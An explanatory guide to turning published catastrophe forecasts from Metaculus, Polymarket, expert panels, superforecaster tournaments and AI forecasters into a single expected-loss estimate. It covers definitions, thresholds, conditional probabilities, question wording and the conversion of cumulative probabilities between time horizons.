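# Combining forecasts with different time horizons into one estimate of a catastrophe

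## What the estimate is and the probability it rests on

A catastrophe estimate is a single figure for the expected harm from a rare disaster over a stated period, usually measured in deaths or money. Governments, insurers and foundations use these figures to compare dangers as different as nuclear war and pandemics. Too few disasters of this size have happened to estimate the risk from past frequency alone, so analysts build the figure from forecasts, which are probabilities that an event will happen by a given date. These forecasts come from people, markets and, more recently, AI systems.

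Published forecasts seldom fit the question. Suppose a foundation wants the expected number of deaths from an AI-caused catastrophe before the end of 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by then. For a disaster that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) reported forecasts from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

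Other panels considered different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* described an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the risk, in 2028 alone, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

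These figures range from under 1% to 62%, but they are mostly compatible because they cover different events and periods, and some are conditional on an assumption about AI progress. None of them is an estimate of the number of deaths.

### Where the probabilities come from

On the website Metaculus, anyone can register and enter a probability for a question, such as whether an event will happen before 1 January 2040. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no, and Metaculus scores users once the answer is known. Its main forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' current forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

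An example in the site's guide, simplified to three users, shows how the median can move even if nobody changes their forecast. On the first day Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws after the third day, only 80% and 20% remain, and the median falls to 50%.

The extra weight on recent forecasts is there because news makes old ones stale. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, in *Kairosis*, describe two common remedies, which are to discount forecasts steadily with age or to keep only the latest 20%. They propose a third, giving most weight to forecasts that came after the last probable shift in opinion, and it beat the standard methods across 650 Metaculus questions. Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. On a question that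 stays open for 25 years, that is two and a half years, so a long-range figure can contain a good deal of old opinion. (Older documents sometimes quote a separate "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted users by their record. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024.)

A prediction market produces a price instead. On Polymarket, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of $0.37 as a 37% chance. The displayed price is the midpoint between the highest offer to buy (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell (the ask). A bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 give $0.37. If the gap is wider than $0.10, the site shows the price of the last trade, however old. Even a narrow gap matters for rare events. With a bid of $0.01 and an ask of $0.05, the site would show 3%, though the orders are about as consistent with 1% or 5%.

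Small forecasting teams publish less often but show more of their reasoning. *Samotsvety probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk* (Samotsvety, 2024) lists individual answers beside the combined one. For a catch-all category of dangers missing from the team's main list, four forecasters gave 30%, 20%, 20% and 15%, which the team combined into 21%. One forecaster wrote that they first thought an unlisted cause of a million deaths in a year was extremely likely, and then looked up the World Health Organization's ten leading causes of death. Many published probabilities are produced in roughly this way.

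Expert panels answer a questionnaire, and the organisers usually report the median answer. In the MIT study, experts rated each risk anonymously over three rounds and saw their peers' reasoning between rounds, a procedure known as the Delphi method. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a more elaborate design from 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its four stages of deliberation involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier, mostly short-range tournaments. The advantage of a panel is that organisers can ask it any question, including one about 2100, but the answers are not updated after the survey.

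AI forecasters, the newest source, are language models with added software that takes them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes it had read a range of websites and returned 7%, with reasons. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default, but it now has its own tool, Autocast, which will forecast almost any question. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* introduces a demonstration in which he and Metaculus's director of product asked Autocast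 whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

All these routes produce a percentage, which looks the same however it was derived. The usual way to check forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, but Harford points out that this is not much use when the event is the death of everyone. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated model or method, and that policymakers may think they are more reliable than they are. This objection is to forecasts of extinction from AI, not to forecasting in general. But it also applies to any estimate calculated from such a forecast, because multiplying a probability by other numbers does not make it more reliable.

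### The terms

The *horizon* of a forecast is the period it covers, from its start date to its closing date. A forecast made on 1 January 2027 about an event before 1 January 2031 has a horizon of four years. On Metaculus, "closing date" means the day when users can no longer enter forecasts, which may be long before the date by which the event must happen. The horizon of a Metaculus forecast therefore ends on the date given in the text of the question.

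A *cumulative probability* is the probability that the event happens at least once within the horizon. The expert medians for an AI catastrophe under rapid progress were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The 5% already contains the 1%, which leaves about four percentage points for the years 2031 to 2050. Someone who adds up the three figures and gets 16% has counted the years to 2030 three times. (A hazard rate, the probability per unit of time given that the event has not happened yet, is a different quantity, and the one that makes it possible to move between horizons.)

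A *conditional probability*, written P(B|A), is the probability of B given that A happens. If 10 of 100 equally likely futures contain a certain war, and 2 of those 10 also contain a famine, then P(famine|war) is 20%, while the probability of both is 2%.

Conditional forecasts are harder to find than ordinary ones. On Metaculus, users forecast a question twice, once assuming that another question resolves yes and once assuming that it resolves no. Metaculus later annuls the forecast whose assumption proved false. Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* attributes this partly to the trouble of refunding every bet when the condition fails, and partly to gamblers not wanting to wait fifty years for a payoff. AI systems will answer a conditional question immediately, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them,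 about a year before that post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. So for now, the conditional probabilities in a catastrophe estimate are likely to come from panels or from the analyst.

A conditional probability also doesn't imply causation. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then persists, a bad economy is more likely given an opposition victory, even though the victory didn't cause it. The conditional probability is the right input for calculating an expected loss, but estimating how many deaths would be averted by preventing the first event requires knowing that event's causal effect.

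*Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. Odds are used in pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single number.

The *expected loss* is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1% chance of 50 million deaths and a 99% chance of none gives an expected loss of 500,000 deaths. This figure is useful for comparing risks, but it isn't a prediction, because either 50 million people die or none do.

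### The formula and an example

For a catastrophe that begins with some identifiable first event, the expected loss by a date T is:

Expected loss by T = sum over paths of P(first event by T) × P(catastrophe by T | first event) × E(loss | catastrophe)

A path is one way of reaching the catastrophe, and E(loss | catastrophe) is the average loss if the catastrophe happens by that path. The two probabilities form a chain, and a longer path has more conditional probabilities in it. The paths must not overlap, or the sum includes some futures twice. The formula excludes losses from first events that don't lead to the catastrophe.

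In an invented example, an agency that manages food reserves wants to estimate the expected deaths from a global famine that begins between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036. One path to such a famine starts with a very large volcanic eruption that dims the sun and ruins harvests. Say the probability of such an eruption in those ten years is 5%, the probability of a famine with at least 10 million deaths, given the eruption, is 20%, and the average death toll of such a famine is 30 million.

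0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, a 1% chance of eruption and famine by the end of 2036

0.01 × 30,000,000 = 300,000 expected deaths

A second path might be a crop disease that spreads worldwide in a decade without such an eruption, a condition that keeps the two paths from overlapping. If the probability of this is 10%, the chance of famine given the disease is 4%, and a famine kills 20 million people on average, the second path adds 0.10 × 0.04 × 20,000,000 = 80,000 expected deaths. The expected loss over both paths is then 380,000 deaths.

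### The steps, in order

The example started from a single probability of 5%. In practice, the agency would more likely find a 2% forecast from a platform for an eruption by the end of 2031 and a 6% forecast from a team of forecasters for one by the end of 2036. For the eruption path, the steps from these forecasts to the 300,000 are as follows.

1. Fix the outcome. Here it is a famine that kills at least 10 million people and begins by the end of 2036, and the agency must also decide whether deaths after 2036 count. If the threshold stays vague, someone may pick up a 60% forecast that an eruption leads to a famine with 100,000 deaths, multiply it by 30 million all the same, and arrive at 900,000.

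2. Check that the forecasts describe the same event. The platform may count any eruption above a certain volume of ash, and the team only those that cool the climate. Without the check, the agency averages two different risks and then attaches a 20% chance of famine that belongs to only one of them.

3. Convert everything to one horizon. If the yearly risk is constant, 2% over five years is about 4% over ten. Combining the raw 2% with the team's 6% would give roughly 3.5%, and the estimate would sink to about 210,000 deaths for no reason except a difference in dates.

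4. Pool the forecasts that still disagree. The platform's 4% and the team's 6% combine to about 5%. An agency that just picks one gets 240,000 deaths or 360,000, and the choice is easy to make after seeing which answer is more welcome.

5. Multiply the conditional probabilities. It is tempting to use a plain forecast of famine where the conditional one belongs, because plain forecasts are easier to find. If the chance of such a famine from any cause is 1.5%, the product becomes 0.05 × 0.015 × 30 million, or 22,500 deaths. That treats the famine as no likelier after an eruption than before it.

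6. Attach the loss, from a severity model, which is a model of how large the loss is if the event happens. The average matters here, and it can lie far from the typical case. Suppose nine in ten such famines kill 15 million people and one in ten kills 165 million. The average is 30 million, and an agency that enters the typical 15 million halves its estimate.

7. Test the result by changing the inputs. If the experts' 20% could as easily have been 5% or 50%, the expected loss lies anywhere from 75,000 to 750,000 deaths. An agency that skips the test will publish 300,000 and may choose between two policies on a difference of 20,000.

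## Defining the outcome and checking that the forecasts describe the same event

The agency in the famine example could not use anyone's forecast until it had decided what counted as a famine. Every catastrophe estimate likewise starts with a definition, which should state the event, its size, its cause and its dates in one sentence. "At least 10% of the world's population dies within five years, from any cause, starting before the end of 2100" is a workable definition. "A global catastrophe this century" is too vague, because one forecaster will take it to mean a million deaths and another will take it to mean human extinction.

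In *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, Michael Aird lists common mistakes in collecting estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People combine forecasts that have different horizons or describe different events, such as extinction and the collapse of civilisation, or a state detonating a nuclear weapon and a nuclear war that kills a million people. Aird proposes a public database that sorts estimates by type and uses a stated method to extrapolate them to a few key quantities, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict.

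Aird also gives reasons why such a collection might do harm. The estimates may be poor, and seeing them in a table can lead readers to give one kind of evidence too much weight. Forecasters also read each other's estimates, so several entries may reflect a single opinion. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), the background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant who then answered 5% added less evidence than an independent forecaster would have.

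For each forecast, an analyst can catch most of these problems by writing down seven things:

- the event and its threshold, meaning what has to happen and how bad it has to be
- the start date and the closing date
- the date on which the analyst read the forecast
- any condition attached to it
- who forecast, and how the organisers put the question
- the summary statistic, such as a mean or a median
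- what the number measures, which is not always a probability

### Thresholds

Metaculus has a series of questions about global disasters before 2100, which began in October 2018 under the name Ragnarök. In these questions, a catastrophe is a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years, and near-extinction is a catastrophe in which the fall reaches 95% within 25 years. On 24 September 2023, the forecasts, weighted by users' track records, were as follows.

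| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | none given |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each, which comes to 12.16%. The same calculation for near-extinction gives 3.65%.

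Two numbers very similar to those in the table, 12.16% and 3.66%, circulate as rival forecasts of one event, a population fall of more than 95%. The first is attributed to the ordinary Community Prediction and the second to the track-record-weighted one. The match with the table suggests that somebody mistook two thresholds for two groups of forecasters. If so, pooling the numbers would average the chance of losing a tenth of humanity with the chance of losing more than 95% of it.

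The table also shows that no single factor converts the probability at one threshold into the probability at the other. Catastrophe is almost 50 times as likely as near-extinction for nuclear war, but less than twice as likely for AI.

On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast probability that humans will go extinct before 2100 has been 0.3%. This can be consistent with the 3.66%, because a 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people alive. The two figures agree if the probability of extinction, given such a fall, is about 8%, or about 14% if the extinction forecast is 0.5%. It is unclear whether 8% is believable. Most of the 3.66% comes from AI, so accepting both figures means accepting that an AI disaster that kills 95% of people would usually leave survivors. The users who answered the extinction question may never have considered this, since different people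 forecast on different questions.

Forecasts for nested events contradict each other outright only when the narrower event gets the higher probability. This happened in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave a higher probability of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment when the question specified that humans had lost control of the AI.

Forecasts use the word "catastrophe" for different thresholds. In the Delphi study behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The study covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, so a risk could also qualify without causing any deaths. The XPT's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The MIT experts gave most kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while the median superforecaster in the XPT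 gave 9% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. These forecasts are compatible because the XPT's threshold is so much higher.

The XPT's organisers spent about six months on definitions. One of them, Ezra Karger, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that earlier work on "AI risk" had covered everything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, so the organisers gave participants about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The label still needs checking against the definition, because "extinction" in the XPT meant a population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. This probably changes the probability little, but it is relevant to anyone who needs the chance that nobody survives.

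### Dates and conditions

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% for 2021 to 2120. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war by 2100. Ord's figure covers some twenty more years and also includes disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery. Ord's probability of extinction by 2100 must therefore be lower than 0.1%, and it may well be lower than the superforecasters' figure.

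The closing date also needs a day and a month. "By 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, and that one-year difference is a fifth of a five-year horizon. The start date matters if time has passed since the forecast. The MIT experts' forecasts cover 2025 to 2030, so anyone who uses them at the end of 2026 has to remove the risk for the time that has already passed.

When a forecaster has answered for several dates, the answers are easy to check for consistency, because a cumulative probability can't fall as the horizon gets longer. One XPT participant recalled seeing people give a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050. Such answers are better evidence of how closely the forecaster was paying attention than of how large the risk is.

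The date on which a forecast was read matters most for platforms, where the number keeps changing. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the Ragnarök forecast of an AI catastrophe doubled from 3.06% to 6.16%, while the one for engineered pathogens fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. One online summary of the series updated its table in 2023 but kept an old sentence underneath that put the total risk of near-extinction at about 1.9%, when the figure for AI alone was 3.39%. For a panel, the date to record is the date of the survey. XPT participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

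People often leave out a forecast's conditions when they quote it. The MIT finding that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe applies to "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. When the experts instead assumed practical, cost-effective measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

Both forecasts are conditional, one on business as usual and the other on the measures being taken. To get an unconditional forecast, the analyst has to estimate how likely each scenario is. If the risk is 12% under business as usual and 7% with the measures, and the two scenarios are equally likely, the unconditional probability is 9.5%. Using 12% as the unconditional forecast assumes that the measures are certain not to be taken.

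### The forecasters and the average

In 2022 the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a catastrophe in which misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, takes control by 2100. People compared this with the Ragnarök figure for AI, which was 2 to 2.5%. Some of the gap arises because the forecasts describe different events, since an AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, but much of the rest is probably disagreement between the forecasters.

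A Samotsvety member who defended the 25% gave Metaculus little weight, arguing that the site rewarded quick forecasts on many questions. The member guessed that fewer than a fifth of the site's AI forecasters had done serious reading on the subject. Metaculus users had also joked that the best strategy on extinction questions was to enter the lowest possible number, because nobody would be around to lose points, though it is hard to know how many did so. The Samotsvety member also warned readers not to overestimate the precision of the team's own figures.

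When two groups answer different questions, we can't tell how much of the gap between their forecasts is real disagreement. The XPT avoided this problem by giving experts and superforecasters the same definitions. It ran from June to October 2022. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. Participants first answered alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and finally each team saw the forecasts of other teams. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage.

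Experts and superforecasters still disagreed after all this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's probability of extinction by 2100 as 6% and the median superforecaster's as 1%. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The experts were not more pessimistic about every risk, since both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, for which there is a usable historical record.

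A shared definition does not make the sample representative. The organisers recruited experts partly through their own professional networks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), and those who stayed may have been the ones who already took such risks seriously. The experts' 6% estimate therefore can't be taken as the view of the field as a whole.

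Reporting the mean instead of the median can change a figure by about a third. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave their probabilities of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, because a minority gave very high answers. The XPT's headline figures are medians and the MIT study's are means, so they could differ even if both groups held the same range of opinions.

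### The format of the question

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' figure, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

The institute then asked people from the same sample again in a different format. They saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. Instead of entering a percentage, they filled in the X in "1 in X". The median probability of extinction from any cause dropped by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and that of extinction from AI dropped to 1 in 30 million.

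The examples and the form of the answer changed at the same time, so we can't tell which change caused the result. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have had no feeling for such small probabilities, or they may have meant only "very unlikely" and chosen the closest available answer.

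The public's second answer, 1 in 15 million, looks too low. Both XPT groups put the risk from natural causes alone at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times as high. The public's first answer, given as a percentage, may still be too high.

The institute had not tried the same change of format on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview, which leaves an important gap. An employee of the institute, commenting under its announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

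Smaller changes in wording can also affect a forecast. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, it was 2116. Few people would expect these events to be 69 years apart, even if they are different events, as a member of the LEAP survey team has argued. An analyst should therefore record the exact wording of the question beside the number.

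### What the number measures

A percentage in a forecasting report is not necessarily a probability. The clearest example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 to survey more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute's announcement shortened this to a 23% chance of rapid progress.

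The 23% was a predicted share of votes; the institute had not asked for that probability. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

In a note of 14 November in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that the report presented the shares as probabilities. A note of 20 November explains why this might be wrong. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast, where a model that predicts Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote might put his chance of winning at 70% or 90%, rather than 55%.

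The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers could be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the expert expects about 86% of the panel to vote "rapid", and if it doesn't, about 20% will vote that way anyway. The expected share is

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = about 35%.

LEAP scores these answers by squared error, which makes the average the best answer, so this expert should enter 35%. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier of the two worlds. The expert's actual belief, 23%, does not appear in the data under either rule.

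Reversing the calculation gives the probability of rapid progress implied by an expert's answer. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel entered 23%, that probability would be (23 − 20)/(86 − 20), or about 5%. If the expert thought the panel infallible, it would be 23%. Nobody recorded what the experts thought of the panel, so an answer of 23% could reflect either probability.

Even this assumes that people answered the question as written. A footnote in the report described another question, the probability that the panel would choose each scenario. titotal argued that if the report had mixed up three questions, respondents probably had too. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted to mixing them up.

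A member of the institute's report team first agreed to restore the words "best matching" but defended presenting the shares as probabilities. By 2 December, after exchanges with titotal, the institute had changed both the report and the announcement, where it now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The institute still had a reason to ask about votes, which anyone can count. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and then nobody could score a forecast of "rapid progress". Karger added that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the error concerned only one of 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and an obvious one to quote. titotal suggested asking for the plain probability and asking about the panel separately. The Forecasting Research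 Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later wave, in which the institute asked panellists when they expected a rapid-progress scenario.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, which asks people to predict other people's answers, for questions that nobody can score soon enough to be useful. Karger and colleagues tested it on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions with known answers. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people who got no reward.

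In reciprocal scoring, people predict other people's probabilities, so their answers are also probabilities. In the XPT, each participant gave a personal probability for the long-range risks and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The data therefore contain three columns of percentages for the same risk, and an analyst should normally use the personal one.

### Inputs that fail the check

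Few forecasts pass on all seven points. An analyst can adjust a forecast that fails by a stated factor, use it as a bound, or drop it. For example, if the outcome is a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before the end of 2100, some of the figures above would fare as follows.

| Input | Mismatch | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 6.16% for an AI catastrophe | dates from September 2023 | replace with a current reading |
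| Metaculus, 3.39% for near-extinction from AI | threshold too high | lower bound |
| Samotsvety, 25% for an AI takeover | different event | adjust |
| MIT, at least 10% for most AI risks by 2030 | threshold too low, horizon too short, condition attached | drop for 2100 |
| LEAP, 23% for rapid progress | share of votes, and no catastrophe | drop |

To adjust a forecast, the analyst multiplies it by a stated number and defends that number. If half of all AI takeovers would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, Samotsvety's 25% becomes 12.5%. That figure covers only part of the outcome, because it leaves out AI disasters without a takeover, such as an epidemic of a pathogen that someone designed with an AI's help. The half is also a guess. If it could as easily be a fifth or nine-tenths, the result ranges from 5% to 22.5%, and the analyst should use that range in later calculations.

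A forecast of a narrower event gives a lower bound on the probability of a broader one without any guesswork. Every near-extinction in the Ragnarök series is also a catastrophe, so a forecaster who gives 3.39% for near-extinction from AI must give at least 3.39% for the outcome defined here. Similarly, the probability of an event by 2050 is a minimum for its probability by 2100. People who reject a forecast may also reject the bound derived from it.

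A forecast can fail to provide a bound if it differs from the target event in two ways that have opposite effects. The MIT threshold is far lower than 10% of humanity, which raises the probability, but the MIT horizon ends seventy years too early, which lowers it. The MIT figure could therefore be higher or lower than the figure for 2100. For an estimate that also ended in 2030 and assumed business as usual, the same experts' probability for a given risk would be a valid upper bound, though probably a very loose one.

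Dropping a forecast is right when there is no defensible factor for adjusting it. Adjusting the LEAP figure would require each expert's opinion of the panel, and the public's extinction estimates would need a correction factor somewhere between 1 and 750,000. Analysts can always find some fault in a number they dislike, so it is safer to fill in the checklist and choose how to treat each forecast with the percentages hidden.

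## Converting forecasts to one time horizon

Forecasts of the same event often cover periods that end on different dates. If one forecaster gives 10% by the end of 2050 and another gives 4% by the end of 2036, we can't tell from the percentages alone whether they disagree. An analyst has to convert one forecast to the other's time horizon, which requires assuming how the risk varies over the years. The arithmetic is short, and most of the mistakes come from this assumption.

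### A constant rate

The simplest assumption is that the yearly risk never changes. Let p be the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p)(1 − p), and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. In all other futures the event happens at least once, so the cumulative probability is

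P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

A second version uses the hazard rate h. Cut each year into n short steps, each with a risk of h/n. The chance of getting through T years is then (1 − h/n)^(nT), which approaches exp(−hT) as the steps get shorter. This gives

P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT).

The two formulas agree when h = −ln(1 − p). A yearly probability of 1% corresponds to a hazard rate of 1.005% a year, so the difference hardly matters for rare events. But for a yearly probability of 50%, the hazard rate is 69% a year.

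Many people skip both formulas and multiply the yearly risk by the number of years. For a risk of 1% a year, the results compare as follows.

| Years | Multiplication | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 25% | 22.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

Multiplying a probability to cover a longer period overestimates the risk because it counts a future with two events twice. The relative error is roughly half the product, so a product of 10% should be about 9.5%. The forecasts are rough, so multiplication is accurate enough for products up to about 10%.

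To move a forecast from one horizon to another at a constant rate, raise the chance of no event to the ratio of the two horizons:

P(new) = 1 − (1 − P(old))^(new years/old years).

If the forecaster who gave 10% by the end of 2050 made that forecast at the start of 2027, the horizon is 24 years. For the ten years to the end of 2036, the formula gives 1 − 0.9^(10/24), or 4.3%, so this forecaster and the one who gave 4% nearly agree. For the 74 years to the end of 2100, it gives 27.7%, whereas multiplying 10% by 74/24 would give 30.8%.

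The same formula can adjust a forecast for time that has already passed. For example, if a forecast is 12% for the six years from 2025 to 2030 and the first two years pass without the event, the risk for the remaining four is 1 − 0.88^(4/6), or 8.2%.

### Forecasts for several dates

When the same people have forecast for two dates, the analyst can let the rate differ before and after the first one. Let P1 be the cumulative probability by the earlier date and P2 the one by the later date. To reach the later date without the event, the world must first reach the earlier date without it and then get through the years between. If q is the risk in those years, given survival to the first date, then

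1 − P2 = (1 − P1)(1 − q), and so q = 1 − (1 − P2)/(1 − P1).

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) converts the XPT's forecasts of a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years into an annual risk. The median expert forecast was 1.22% by the end of 2030 and 8% by the end of 2050. The risk between those dates is 1 − 0.92/0.9878, or 6.9%, and spreading it evenly over twenty years gives about 0.35% a year.

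| Period | Experts, cumulative | Experts, per year | Superforecasters, cumulative | Superforecasters, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 1.22% | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 2030–2050 | 8% | 0.35% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| 2050–2100 | 10.25% | 0.05% | 4% | 0.05% |

The yearly risk in the experts' forecasts doubles after 2030, then falls to a seventh of that level after 2050. A constant yearly risk of 0.14% would give a total risk of 10.25% by 2100, but only 3.7% by 2050, less than half of what the experts forecast for 2050.

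Clancy regards the changes in the rate as weak evidence, because most of them are small compared with the spread of opinion and there were only 14 biosecurity experts. The forecasts are also medians, and different people may have given the median answers for 2050 and 2100, so the 0.05% a year may not match anybody's view. An analyst who has the individual answers should convert each person's forecasts separately.

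The first rate also depends on how one counts the years. Clancy subtracted 2023 from 2030 and used seven years. But the XPT's question ran to the end of 2030, eight years from the start of 2023. Using eight years, the experts' first rate is 0.15%.

For a date between two forecasts, the analyst applies the interval's rate to the part of the interval that has passed. By the end of 2040, the experts' risk of an engineered pandemic would be 1 − 0.9878 × 0.9314^(10/20), or 4.7%. Beyond the last forecast, there is no later forecast to constrain the estimate. If the experts had stopped at 2050, someone who extended their rate for 2030 to 2050 would have estimated 23% by 2100, more than twice their actual answer. The LEAP medians for an AI catastrophe also cover three dates, so the same calculation can be applied to them.

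### Risk in a crisis

Assuming a constant rate is most obviously wrong when the forecast concerns a crisis. In October 2022, as Russia was losing ground in Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) put the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon there within a month at 5.3%. At a constant rate, the probability within a year would be 1 − 0.947^12, or 48%, but the team's forecast for the year was 16%.

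The two forecasts are consistent if the monthly risk falls after the first month. The formula for two dates gives a risk of 1 − 0.84/0.947, or 11.3%, for the remaining eleven months. That is about 1.1% a month, a fifth of the first month's risk. All seven forecasters thought the risk would fall, although they disagreed greatly about its size.

| Next month | Next year | Year at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
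| 27% | 38% | 98% |
| 9% | 42% | 68% |
| 8% | 20% | 63% |
| 7% | 11% | 58% |
| 4% | 11% | 39% |
| 2% | 11% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

It makes sense to assume that risk falls over time in a crisis, because crises tend either to get worse quickly or to settle down. One forecaster "frontloaded a lot of the risk into the next month", but also expected a gradual build-up with warning signs before any nuclear attack, which is, if anything, a reason to put less of the risk in the first month. So the direction of the adjustment is fairly reliable, but its size is a judgement.

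Converting the yearly figure to a monthly one produces the opposite error. At a constant rate, 16% a year is 1.4% a month. Someone who used that monthly figure to decide whether to stay in Kyiv that October would have been relying on about a quarter of the team's actual forecast for the month.

A crisis forecast also expires quickly. On 19 October, about two weeks after correcting its figures, Samotsvety added a note that they seemed a bit out of date. (The forecast was the first step in a longer chain, which ended with a nuclear weapon hitting London.)

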